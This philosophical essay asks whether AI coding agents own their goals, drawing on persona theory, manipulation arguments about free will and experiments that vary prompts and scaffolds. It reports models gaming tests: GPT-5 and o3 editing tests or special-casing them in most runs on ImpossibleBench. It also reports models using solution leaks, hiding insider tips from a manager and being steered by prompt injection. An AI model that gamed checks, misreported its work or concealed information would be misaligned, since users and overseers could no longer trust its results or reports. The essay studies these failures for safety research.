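Some of the behaviour of AI assistants is also easier to explain if they are characters drawn from human writing. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training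 rewarded this goal, which is a cliché of stories about AI takeover. So even a goal stated explicitly in a model's reasoning may be a guess about what such a character would want.

Evidence also comes from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment, so that strengthening or weakening it changes how badly the model behaves. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human types. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would bias this evidence towards those patterns.

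*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from work on self-recognition. Some models can recognize text they wrote, but only after post-training. On this account, if such a model has a "self" at all, that self is the Assistant.

Some results fit the character view less well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then took that back. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no recognisable character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues treat these as failures of execution. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but is still portraying the character either way. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory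 harder to refute, because a defender could dismiss almost any uncharacteristic behaviour as a failure of execution.

### Whether there is anyone behind the character

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. If all the goals in an assistant's behaviour belong to the Assistant character, we could predict that behaviour by knowing the character well enough. But something else might have goals too, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities.

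On one extreme view, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, and the Assistant is its friendly mask. The model has alien goals of its own, plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals, and could stop playing it. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system or the laws of physics in a simulated world. It determines what the Assistant does but has no goals of its own.

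Between these extremes, the model might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know about them, so the user would be misled even though no character lies. The router would be much less sophisticated than the characters it selects, so its "goal" would probably be easy to predict from the training.

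A second human-like character could also play the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. An unfaithful actor might have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. Or the model might be telling a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, although the assistant does not plan to.

When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file instead of writing a poem. If the model were an agent with its own goals, apart from those of the Assistant character, we might expect some sign of them in such settings, but usually there is none.

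In the other experiment, the researchers wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that meant the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants, the model it was built from typically gave the two sides about equal chances. So post-training had changed what the model predicted even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. Perhaps the model has preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's preferences carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think this evidence settles the matter.

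Proponents of the persona theory have a reason to expect characters to account for most of an assistant's goals. By the time post-training begins, the model can already simulate people who pursue goals, and training tends to adapt what is there, much as evolution turned one pattern of forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. But networks that started from random numbers have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples or a character to play, through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. If developers use much more of this kind of training on language models, goals that belong to no character become more likely. Researchers have begun to study whether such training teaches models to seek reward. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on an internet forum, calls the persona theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave later.

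### Characters in the conversation

Marks and colleagues place the character in the model's simulation, whereas *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) places it in the conversation. The paper takes an interpretationist approach and borrows Dennett's term "real patterns" for regularities that make a system easier to predict.

By this standard, the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons come close to having minds. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, and Callum can predict Roberta's next move by asking what the Queen wants. But a simpler explanation needs only the minds of the two players, instead of four minds. Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about what the Queen would do. This explains her moves just as well, and it also accounts for what happens when a player steps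 out of character.

Keeling and Street think that this simpler explanation fails for a language model, because there is no equivalent of Roberta. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one conversation, and even a single model shows no coherent psychology outside its dialogues. They also don't think the user makes the character up, the way the castaway in the film *Cast Away* makes up Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. Users who disagree about whether a character will refuse a request can find out by making the request, whereas two castaways who disagreed about what Wilson wanted couldn't find out who was right. On this view the character has a mind of its own that exists only while a conversation brings it out. A character that the model could play but hasn't played is only a potential mind.

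The case against the model having goals of its own, separate from the character's, is weaker than the rest of the argument. Ten copies of a model have the same weights, so if training had given the model a goal, all ten would have it. The coin-flip experiment also suggests that some preferences show up when the Assistant isn't speaking.

It is also unclear how well the view fits a coding loop, where most of the exchange is between the model and the scaffold. Keeling and Street say that a character emerges when two parties model each other's minds, which a test runner does not do. Still, an observer could use the character's goals to predict which file it will open next, and then check. The character must also be rich enough to be worth interpreting. Keeling and Street doubt that a model told only "You are a pirate" has a pirate's mind, because the instruction and the model's design already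 explain the pirate talk. The character produced by "You are a careful programmer" may be no richer unless post-training has added to it.

### What should change when the character changes

These disagreements matter in practice because they lead to different predictions. If a goal belongs to the model, it should persist when the model plays a different character. If it belongs to a character, it should disappear when the character does. And if the character exists in the conversation, its goal should survive a change of model, provided the new model can play the part well enough. Keeling and Street compare such a character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn.

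In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's internal activity changes with the character it plays. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, and scored each task based on these choices. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal activity. The probe's predicted scores were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones while the model played the Assistant, but this order reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

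The characters had different preferences, but Gilg and colleagues found that they shared some of the machinery behind them. The evil character's preferences were slightly opposed to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have predicted them badly. Instead, the probe's predictions correlated positively with the evil character's preferences, at 0.24. By adjusting the network's activity in the direction the probe had identified, the researchers moved the chance that the model would choose a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six characters. In open-ended conversations, the same adjustment seemed to make the evil character more evil.

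So the characters seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms to value different things. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that all the characters shared, as they might if a single agent were playing them. But the evidence has limits. Most of the characters came from prompts. On a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the researchers could not control choices in this way, and a probe trained on the Assistant gave almost no information about a version of that model that had been retrained as a sadist. The experiment measured choices between tasks, so it could have missed a goal that affects how a model carries out a task.

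To test whether the goal of making tests pass belongs to the model in a coding loop, a researcher could have the model play a character who wouldn't share that goal. Replacing a careless programmer with a careful one might not remove the goal, because most programmers want their tests to pass. An auditor whose job is to find as many failing tests as possible would be a better choice. If the loop still changed expected totals to make tests pass while playing the auditor, the goal would be unlikely to belong to the character. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a model with a hidden goal might suppress the behaviour whenever it would look out of place, and traits of the Assistant might carry over to the auditor.

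### Who edited the test

| Where the goal is | Whose goal the edit served | What should happen if the loop plays the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, which uses the character | The model's | It still makes tests pass, unless that would expose it |
| In a mechanism that selects characters | The mechanism's, if it has goals at all | It may slip into another character who will make the edit |
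| In a character that a neutral model simulates | The programmer character's | It reports the failing test |
| In a character that exists in the conversation | The character's in that run | It reports the failing test, even if a similar model takes over |

If training gave the model a goal of passing tests by any means, the model edited the test intentionally. Its basic action was producing the tool call, and the programmer was a character it was playing. That character would then be much like Peacocke's patient, whose movements matched his intentions but were produced by the neurophysiologist.

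If nobody is behind the character, it is harder to say what acted. A novelist's idea of a murderer's desires helps cause the sentence describing the murder, but the novelist writes it for reasons of their own, and nobody dies. A neutral simulator has no reasons of its own, but the tool call changes a real file. The only thing in the causal history that resembles a desire is the model's representation of what the programmer wants. An interpretationist can accept this representation as the programmer's desire if it predicts the edit. A realist may object that representing a desire is not the same as having one, as the story of Linda and David shows. A defender of the character has to reply that the representation becomes a desire when it directs real operations and corrects them as results come in.

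Whether the final message was a lie also depends on which character the model was playing. If the programmer knew the invoices were still wrong and wanted to look finished, "all tests pass" was an attempt to mislead the user. But when the test kept failing, the model might have switched to playing a programmer who sincerely believed the expected total was out of date. That programmer would have made an honest mistake, but the switch would still have led to passing tests and a misled user.

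## Whether a goal must originate in a system to be its own

Everyone in this dispute can agree that people helped to cause the loop's goal of a clean test run, whether through a prompt or through training. They disagree about whether this stops the goal from being the loop's own. Shkolnikov counts a goal from a prompt or from training as supplied from outside, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count a goal that a programmer typed into a file as the system's desire. Shkolnikov's side of the argument relies on an origin condition:

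> A goal that guides a system's behaviour is the system's own only if the goal originated in that system.

The requirement that a goal originate in a system can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading comes from the debate about free will, where McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, calls it the ultimacy condition. A goal meets this condition only if the system contributed some necessary cause of its having the goal, and nothing outside the system was ever sufficient for that contribution. Robert Kane applies a similar idea to *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members do whatever they want because they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane thinks their wills are not their own because their conditioners created their purposes. The loose reading excludes only goals that another agent supplied.

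The obvious objection is that human goals come from outside too. People get hunger from their genes, ambitions from their parents and errands from other people. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Events before a person's birth were then sufficient for everything that person contributed, so on the strict reading nobody has ever had a goal of their own. The loose reading avoids this result but has trouble with errands, because someone who posts a letter for a neighbour got the goal from the neighbour but still posts the letter intentionally.

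Someone who thinks a goal must originate in a system to be its own can answer that a person who helps a neighbour when asked already wanted to be neighbourly, and the request only told them how. But that wish probably came from their upbringing, and we could describe a model in the same way if training had made it helpful and a prompt had filled in the details. The defender of this view therefore has to find a relevant difference between a developer's training and a parent's. Philosophers have looked for such a difference in cases of manipulation.

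### The four cases of Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom devised the best-known series of these cases to show that people do not deserve blame for actions determined by causes beyond their control. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms. White for selfish reasons and does. He acts in character, wants to have the desire he acts on, would respond to different reasons, and can often regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if determinism is true, have proposed that conditions like these are enough for free action.

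1. Neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain by radio press a button just before he starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists built Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way. They cannot control him afterwards, but in his present circumstances the programming leads inevitably to the killing.
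3. Strict training by his family and community made Plum just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and is just as selfish.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth. A critic might object that the involvement of other agents is a relevant difference. Pereboom replies, in a passage Matheson (2015) quotes in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance and induces the same states in Plum, who seems no more responsible than before.

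In Pereboom's original 2001 version of the first case, the neuroscientists directly produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. Critics objected that this Plum was not an agent at all. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom defends the newer version with the single button press, arguing that agency regularly survives brief outside influences. For example, bad news makes people behave worse, and a bad smell makes them judge others more harshly.

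Pereboom supposes that 15 "egoistic strength units" are just enough to produce Plum's decision, and that the neuroscientists induce exactly 15. The influence is not irresistible, because if Plum had just heard about a pay rise, the decision would have required 16 units and White would have lived. Eddy Nahmias worried that readers would imagine the neuroscientists raising the dose whenever they needed to, which nobody does in the fourth case. Pereboom therefore adds that their equipment can't induce more than 15.

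The argument is about blame, and it assumes that Plum acts in every case. Someone could accept all of it and still say that Plum wanted White dead and acted on that desire. The argument therefore gives no direct support to the origin condition, under which the desire would not be Plum's own.

### Whether the manipulated Plum acts

Buckareff does deny that Plum acts in the first case, but on the grounds that Plum doesn't guide his own deliberation, rather than because of where his goal originated. On this account, to exercise agency, an agent must first acquire an intention in response to reasons and then guide the process until the intention is fulfilled. Plum meets the first requirement, since he forms his own intention to make up his mind about White. But the neuroscientists then steer his deliberation to the result they want, so the causal chain is heteromesial, meaning that it runs through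 the actions of other agents.

Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists' involvement changes what kind of process it is, as giving someone an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning. Determinism has no such effect. In the fourth case, nobody else controls Plum's decision, so he guides it himself even though earlier causes made it inevitable. In the first case, the neuroscientists would undermine his agency even if their button only made the decision more likely.

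This reply works well against the original version, in which the neuroscientists keep intervening. It is less convincing against a single press with a fixed dose. After that press they can't correct anything, and only Plum could respond if his deliberation took an unexpected turn. They seem to have predicted his decision more than guided it. The machine that formed by chance is also a problem for Buckareff, because it has no designer whose intentions it could carry out. On his view, Plum would apparently act if the machine altered his brain, but not if the neuroscientists altered it in exactly the same way.

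Buckareff takes no firm position on the second and third cases, which are the ones most like training a model.

McKenna takes the "hard line" and resists the judgement that Plum is not responsible, even in the first case. Compatibilists can often find a condition that a manipulated agent fails to meet, but their opponents can then adjust the case until the agent meets it. McKenna therefore accepts Pereboom's claim that the cases are alike, but starts from the fourth case and reasons back to the first. In the fourth case, Plum is as complex as any other person. He can feel remorse or pride about the killing, and he grew up learning right from wrong. An undecided reader should treat it as an open question whether he is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it is an open question in the first case too.

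This shows only that Plum is not clearly blameless. McKenna goes further in what he says about agency. He thinks we can understand the first case so that the manipulation constitutes Plum's agency instead of subverting it.

If the hard line is right, we need another explanation for why the manipulated Plum seems so much like a puppet. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how someone acquired their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. Forced manipulation clearly wrongs its victim and raises puzzles about personal identity, and these may be what troubles us. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two other explanations. We may be reacting to the agent's lack of ultimate control, or to the damage manipulation does to the agent's capacities. Only the first would support an origin condition. If the damage is what matters, we should ask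 whether a system can still respond to reasons after the intervention, however it got its goals.

### Four ways to give a loop a goal

The coding loop in the invented case could have gotten its goal of a clean test run from the company's prompt, text planted by a stranger, a late round of training, or its earliest training. None of these origins exactly matches any of Pereboom's cases.

Like the button press, the prompt arrives just before the model starts work. But the button gives Plum nothing to think about, while the model processes the prompt's meaning together with the user's request and any rule against editing tests. If the loop's behaviour depends on that meaning, and it sometimes declines, then the prompt is more like the neighbour's request. The button press is more like what Gilg and colleagues did when they changed a model's choices by adjusting its internal activity.

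The comparison with a request also has a weakness. A person can understand a request without adopting it as a goal, but how far a given model can do the same is an empirical question. A model that adopted every instruction, with nothing to weigh it against, would be closer to Plum with the radio signal in his brain.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a web page or file that the loop will read. Suppose the hidden text says to change the expected total. This is a lot like the newer version of Pereboom's first case, because the influence is brief and covert and someone intends a particular result. But an injection often works by deception. An accountant who is fooled by a forged invoice pays it intentionally, in pursuit of their own goal of settling the firm's bills, without intentionally paying a thief. Likewise, if the model treats the planted sentence as an instruction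 from its user, the loop can make the edit while acting on a goal of doing what its user asks. Attacks that use near-gibberish are more like the button, because they contain no message anyone could mistake for a genuine one.

What the attacker does next also matters. An attacker who plants one sentence and leaves is like the neuroscientists with the fixed dose. But if the sentence sends the loop to a server that issues new instructions after each result, the attacker receives feedback and makes corrections, so on Buckareff's account the edit is the attacker's action.

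An instruction can also steer a loop by accident, much as the machine in the earlier example came together by chance. Suppose a programmer left a note in the test file, "update the expected totals to match the output", for a colleague to follow after a price change. The loop later reads the note and follows it. The text and everything that happens in the model could be exactly the same as if an attacker had planted the note to steer the loop. It would be strange if the edit were the loop's own action in one case and not in the other. The attacker's presence seems to matter for who else acted, and much less for whether the loop did.

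Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights of an existing model, often for a narrower purpose. It resembles Pereboom's second case because developers influence how the system will weigh considerations but take no part in the particular decision. However, Plum's programmers built him from nothing, whereas fine-tuning changes a model that may already have tendencies of its own, which makes it more like brainwashing. Some philosophers think the problem with brainwashing is "bypassing". *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the bypassed capacities as those for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. Fine-tuning seems to bypass any such capacities a model has, because it changes the weights whether or not the model would have endorsed the change. But these philosophers need not think that acting on an attitude acquired in this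 way is enough to remove responsibility.

Developers also know less than Plum's programmers. They may reward a model for passing tests without foreseeing that it will learn to edit the tests. But they can keep training until the model behaves as they want, the kind of persistence Pereboom had to rule out for the neuroscientists. Deliberately training a model to have a goal is therefore more like manipulation than accidentally giving it the same goal is.

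Pre-training looks more like the third and fourth cases. A model picks up patterns from enormous amounts of human writing, as a child picks up the habits of a community, and most of the writers were not trying to give it goals. But Plum's community gave him a settled, selfish character, whereas pre-training may leave a model with many possible characters and no goal of its own. Also, nobody exists before pre-training who could be manipulated, since the network starts from random numbers.

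Mele imagines an agent, Athena, who comes into existence by magic with many beliefs, desires and values already in place. Like a newly trained model, she had no part in forming whatever values she starts with. Cases like this made Mele cautious about what history to require of a responsible agent. A rule that agents must have helped to form their own values would exclude Athena from the start, while a rule that forbids only manipulation might not. If Athena's first action can be her own, the origin of a trained system's goals does not prevent its first action from being its own, provided that it has goals.

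In Pereboom's series of cases, Plum looks more like an ordinary agent as the outside influence on him becomes more remote. A loop doesn't follow this pattern. The prompt is the most recent influence on the model, but also the one it can most easily weigh against others. Pre-training is the most remote, and it has shaped everything the model could weigh it against. We therefore can't tell much about whether a goal is the loop's own from how remote its source is.

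### Other marks of ownership

Ownership might instead depend on how a goal now relates to the rest of the system. The same question arises for people, who can be moved by desires that seem alien to them. An addict may want heroin, believe that a dealer will provide it, and go to the dealer because of this desire and belief, while feeling like a bystander to their own action.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that people identify with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them. An unwilling addict does not want to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt called a creature with no desires about its own desires a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, so skilful planning by a loop would not be evidence that it endorses its goal. Output expressing approval of passing tests would not be evidence either.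 The loop would need a state that is about its goal and affects whether it acts on that goal. For example, if its reasoning rejected the goal of passing the tests whenever that meant editing a test, the rejection would have to stop the edits.

Gary Watson objected that people can also be alienated from their higher-order desires. Kane complains that the citizens of *Walden Two* endorse their desires wholeheartedly because somebody conditioned them to. A developer could similarly train a model to endorse its goals. Frankfurt hints at this worry in his account of free will, where he says that someone may feel a lack of freedom if the match between their desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance" (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College).

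David Velleman looked for a motive that an agent cannot disown. Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, explains that Velleman found it in the desire to act in accordance with reasons, or to do what makes sense to oneself. People who suppressed this desire would also suppress their capacity to be agents. The desire can play the agent's role in a decision by strengthening whichever other motives make the most sense.

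A loop would need a general tendency to do what makes sense in light of its reasons, strong enough to decide between competing courses of action. Language models tend to continue a text coherently, which suggests they might have such a tendency. But a story about a corrupt programmer is coherent too, so the tendency would have to favour coherence with the loop's own reasons. The earlier hypothetical loop that wrote that an edit was forbidden and then made it would be a poor candidate. Speaks also doubts that a single desire can both make someone an agent and decide between competing reasons, as Velleman proposes. Someone can stop caring about the best reasons and still be an agent, and a desire to act for some reason or other does not help them choose between two sets of reasons.

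Michael Bratman's account relies on an agent's policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to a wish for revenge. Such policies represent the agent's own standpoint because they help make the agent's life coherent over time, and because the agent can re-examine and revise them. A loop might have the policy that a failing test is never a reason to change the test. The policy would have to guide how the loop responds to failing tests turn after turn, and the loop would need some way to reconsider it. Having the scaffold insert the policy into every request would not be enough. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman describes adult humans as purposive agents who are also reflective, make plans, and see themselves as lasting through time. A loop without such policies could therefore still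 be a simpler, purposive agent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele argues that no desire could play the role of the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He therefore thinks the search for such a desire is misguided. The reluctant addict does take part in going to the dealer, though in a defective way. The causal theory aims to explain intentional action, so its failure to also explain self-control or wholeheartedness is no objection to it. If Mele is right, a loop need only have a goal and a matching belief that cause its behaviour in the right way, which we can investigate by testing for sensitivity and guidance.

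This seems the best answer to whether a loop acts on a goal, since Frankfurt, Velleman and Bratman describe something that people often fail to achieve. But Mele can say that the human agent is the human being who acts because nobody doubts which being that is. In a loop, the agent could be the model, a character or the assembled system. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the standard causal story and recommends looking at the agent's place in the world instead of looking for an agent among the workings of the mind. For a loop, this seems to favour the assembled system, because the model can't affect files or people without the scaffold.

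### Three meanings of "its own goal"

When people disagree about whether a loop had its own goal, they may have any of three claims in mind:

- the goal guides the loop's behaviour;
- the loop would keep the goal under pressure, for example if someone changed the prompt or argued against it;
- nobody else supplied the goal.

All the goals in the table below guide a loop's behaviour, but they differ in the other two respects.

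| Goal | Would the loop keep it under pressure? | Did someone else supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clean test run, because the company's prompt asks for one | No, it goes when the instruction goes | Yes |
| Keeping passwords secret, because developers trained the model to do so | Yes | Yes |
| Changing expected totals, because training happened to reward it | Yes, if the habit is strong enough | Training caused it, but nobody wanted it |
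| Renaming every file in one style, because a randomly chosen token started the model on it | No | No |

The causal theory requires only that the goal guide the behaviour. Shkolnikov's standard for ownership mostly concerns who supplied the goal, and his evidence would be whether the goal persists when the prompt changes. But the password example shows that a goal supplied by other people can persist. The first example shows that a goal can guide a whole run but disappear as soon as someone rewrites the prompt.

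If the edits stopped once the company removed its instruction about tests, the company would learn where the goal came from and how easily it can be removed, but not whether the goal had been guiding the edits. To learn that, the company would have to leave the instruction in place and block the edit.

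## Experiments that change one part of the loop

Blocking the edit while leaving the instruction in place is a small controlled experiment. The researcher changes one part of the loop, keeps the rest the same and counts how often the behaviour occurs. That part may be the prompt, the scaffold, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, or the model itself.

Write E for an edit to the test, x for the original version of one part, x′ for its replacement, and r for everything else in the loop. The effect of the change is then

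P(E | x, r) − P(E | x′, r)

A large difference in behavior after changing one part shows that the part matters given how the rest of the loop is set up, but not that the part has the goal. Cutting off the electricity would also stop the edits, even though the power supply doesn't have the goal of making the tests pass. To learn about goals, a researcher has to change what the goal would be about without changing the loop's ability to act, or at least know when a change has affected both.

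### Changing the prompt and the rules of the run

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the closest real counterpart to the invented case. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by altering one expected value. The prompt tells the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. A loop that follows these instructions fails the tests, so every pass counts as cheating. This design also prevents one model from seeming more honest than another only because it can solve the task properly.

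On simple tasks, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs under a loose prompt and in 1% under a strict one with instructions to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less on realistic tasks with many files, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

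One of the loose prompts told the model only to implement the function as specified and to leave the tests alone, yet both OpenAI models cheated in more than 85% of runs. The prompt didn't ask them to pass the tests, so that aim must have come from elsewhere, possibly from training or from the scaffold, which reported failed tests after each attempt.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the scaffold. When they allowed several attempts, with feedback on the failures, the average rate of cheating on the harder tasks rose from 33% to 38%. When models could end the run by asking for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. If GPT-5's overriding goal had been to make the tests pass, it would have had no reason to ask for a human. Its behaviour fits a weaker aim, such as ending the run in some acceptable way. But the models were also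 told to ask for a human when the task contained an error, so the experiment changed both the prompt and the scaffold, and we can't tell which change mattered.

The researchers also tried something close to blocking the edit, by making the test files read-only. This worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests. It did not stop other methods, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. The researchers enforced the rule by restoring the original tests before scoring, so some of the decline in cheating may consist of edits that the model still made but that no longer counted. The decline therefore may not show that Opus failed the test for guidance, under which a loop with the goal of a clean run should find another route when one is blocked.

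*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports a similar effect of the prompt on a different shortcut, the use of material that gives away the solution. On one set of programming tasks, models given an ordinary prompt used such material at rates from 55.5% to 89.1%, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to solve the problem independently cut the rate sharply for every model. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt changed by only a few percentage points, up for some models and down for others. So under the ordinary prompt, the models often used the shortcut on tasks they could have solved without it.

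These results fit the view that a loop's goals come from the people who write the prompt. They fit the assembled-system view equally well, because it counts the prompt as part of the agent. Someone who thinks the goals are the model's own can point out that, with the same strict prompt and scaffold, o3 cheated in 33% of runs and GPT-5 in 1%, a difference the prompt doesn't explain.

### Taking the scaffold away

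Shkolnikov proposes the more drastic change of removing the scaffold. If the model then stops pursuing the goal, he infers that the goal came from outside the model, but he infers nothing if the model continues.

These two verdicts are not quite consistent, because if one result of a test counts against a hypothesis, the opposite result must support it to some degree. Suppose a model with no goal of its own would stop in 30% of trials and a model with one would stop in 5%. Stopping is then six times as likely without such a goal, so it is good evidence against one. Continuing is about 1.4 times (95/70) as likely with such a goal, so it is weak evidence for one. Shkolnikov can fairly reply that this support may be tiny.

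A more serious problem is that removing the loop takes away the further calls, the history, the tools and the check on the result all at once. A model that can't run tests can't pursue a clean test run, even if that is its goal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on a standard set of tasks for AI assistants. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Such a large change in a loop's capability could easily be mistaken for a change in its goals.

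The scaffold also affects which of a model's tendencies appear in its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests as chatbots but often carried them out as agents. They also cite a case in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks. Removing that model's scaffold would have stopped the bad behaviour, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the scaffold was the source, because the model had the tendency before it was put in a scaffold.

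Scaffolds also do not affect all models in the same direction. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, both directly and in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the average safety score. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

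The two models' aims may not have changed. When the scaffold split up the multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, which in effect changed the questions. Gringras found that including or removing the options could by itself change a safety score by about 5 to 20 points.

Removing one function at a time is therefore better. In the invented case, the company could keep the tools and the history but let the model decide when to stop. If the edits then ended, the automatic check had been keeping them going, and a missing tool could not explain the result.

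### Supplying a role, an objective or a tactic

Shkolnikov's own trials changed what the prompt supplied. He used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, because he could read the probability of each answer before random sampling picked one. In the insider-trading story he gave them, a system called Alpha makes the trade, then has to report to its manager, Amy, whether it received non-public information before the announcement.

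In one version Amy already knew about the tip, and in another she didn't. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, although concealment earned nothing. So the models, unlike the coin-tossing machine, were sensitive to whether their answer could mislead anyone. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

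Shkolnikov then gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns, and varied whether concealment would keep the profits or lose them. The objective increased concealment in both cases, although a trader who wanted returns should confess when concealment would lose the profits. For Gemma, the increase was 12 points when concealment kept the profits and 3 when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The behaviour therefore followed the goal in the prompt only a little, if at all.

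On the persona theory, a trader obsessed with quarterly returns is the sort of character who hides things, and the model may have imitated that character without working out what would serve its aims. But Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory, because separate checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood the payoffs.

He also tried to separate the character from the model. He told the models that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance had a separate score, then set Alpha's profits against that score. The score had the larger effect, about 6 points against 1 for Gemma and 11 against 3 for Qwen. This looks like a sign that something behind the character cares about scores, though the score was also made up in the prompt, and the "you" it belonged to could have been the Assistant, which is another character. It is also hard to know how large a score should outweigh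 a fictional trader's profits.

The last trial separated the effect of giving a model a goal from the effect of telling it which tactic to use. One prompt gave Alpha only a role. A second added an objective and a reason to hide where the information came from. A third also gave the tactic, which was to credit the trade to public analysis. The third prompt raised concealment over the second by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The gaps were 36 and 29 points when the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before they committed to an answer.

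In these two models, a goal in the prompt produced only part of a strategy, and a person had to supply the rest. This supports the view that the goals and the strategies belong to people. But both models are fairly small, and GPT-4 hid its trade in the original experiment without anyone supplying the tactic. Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that models can't work out deceptive strategies.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested whether an action depends on the one piece of information that should decide it. Each prompt contained fields such as a reason, a memory or a prohibition, and the model chose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, a veto or a delay. In the strictest test, Jia removed the deciding field but kept the surrounding material, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. In another test, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max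 received only the deciding field and still chose correctly every time, though the field there more or less named the action.

Jia also replaced the deciding field with one from a different event. GPT-5.4-mini followed the replacement in 95.8% of cases and qwen3-max in 53.3%. We would expect this from a model that only carries out what the field says, but a model that makes its own decisions might do the same when given the wrong information.

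The measure has some use outside these artificial choices. Adding it to other predictors improved forecasts of whether a model would find the file responsible for a real software problem, from 0.873 to 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jia explicitly declines to infer agency from these results. The experiments show that a particular piece of text controls the action, which both the prompt view and the assembled-system view predict.

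### Stated reasons and actual causes

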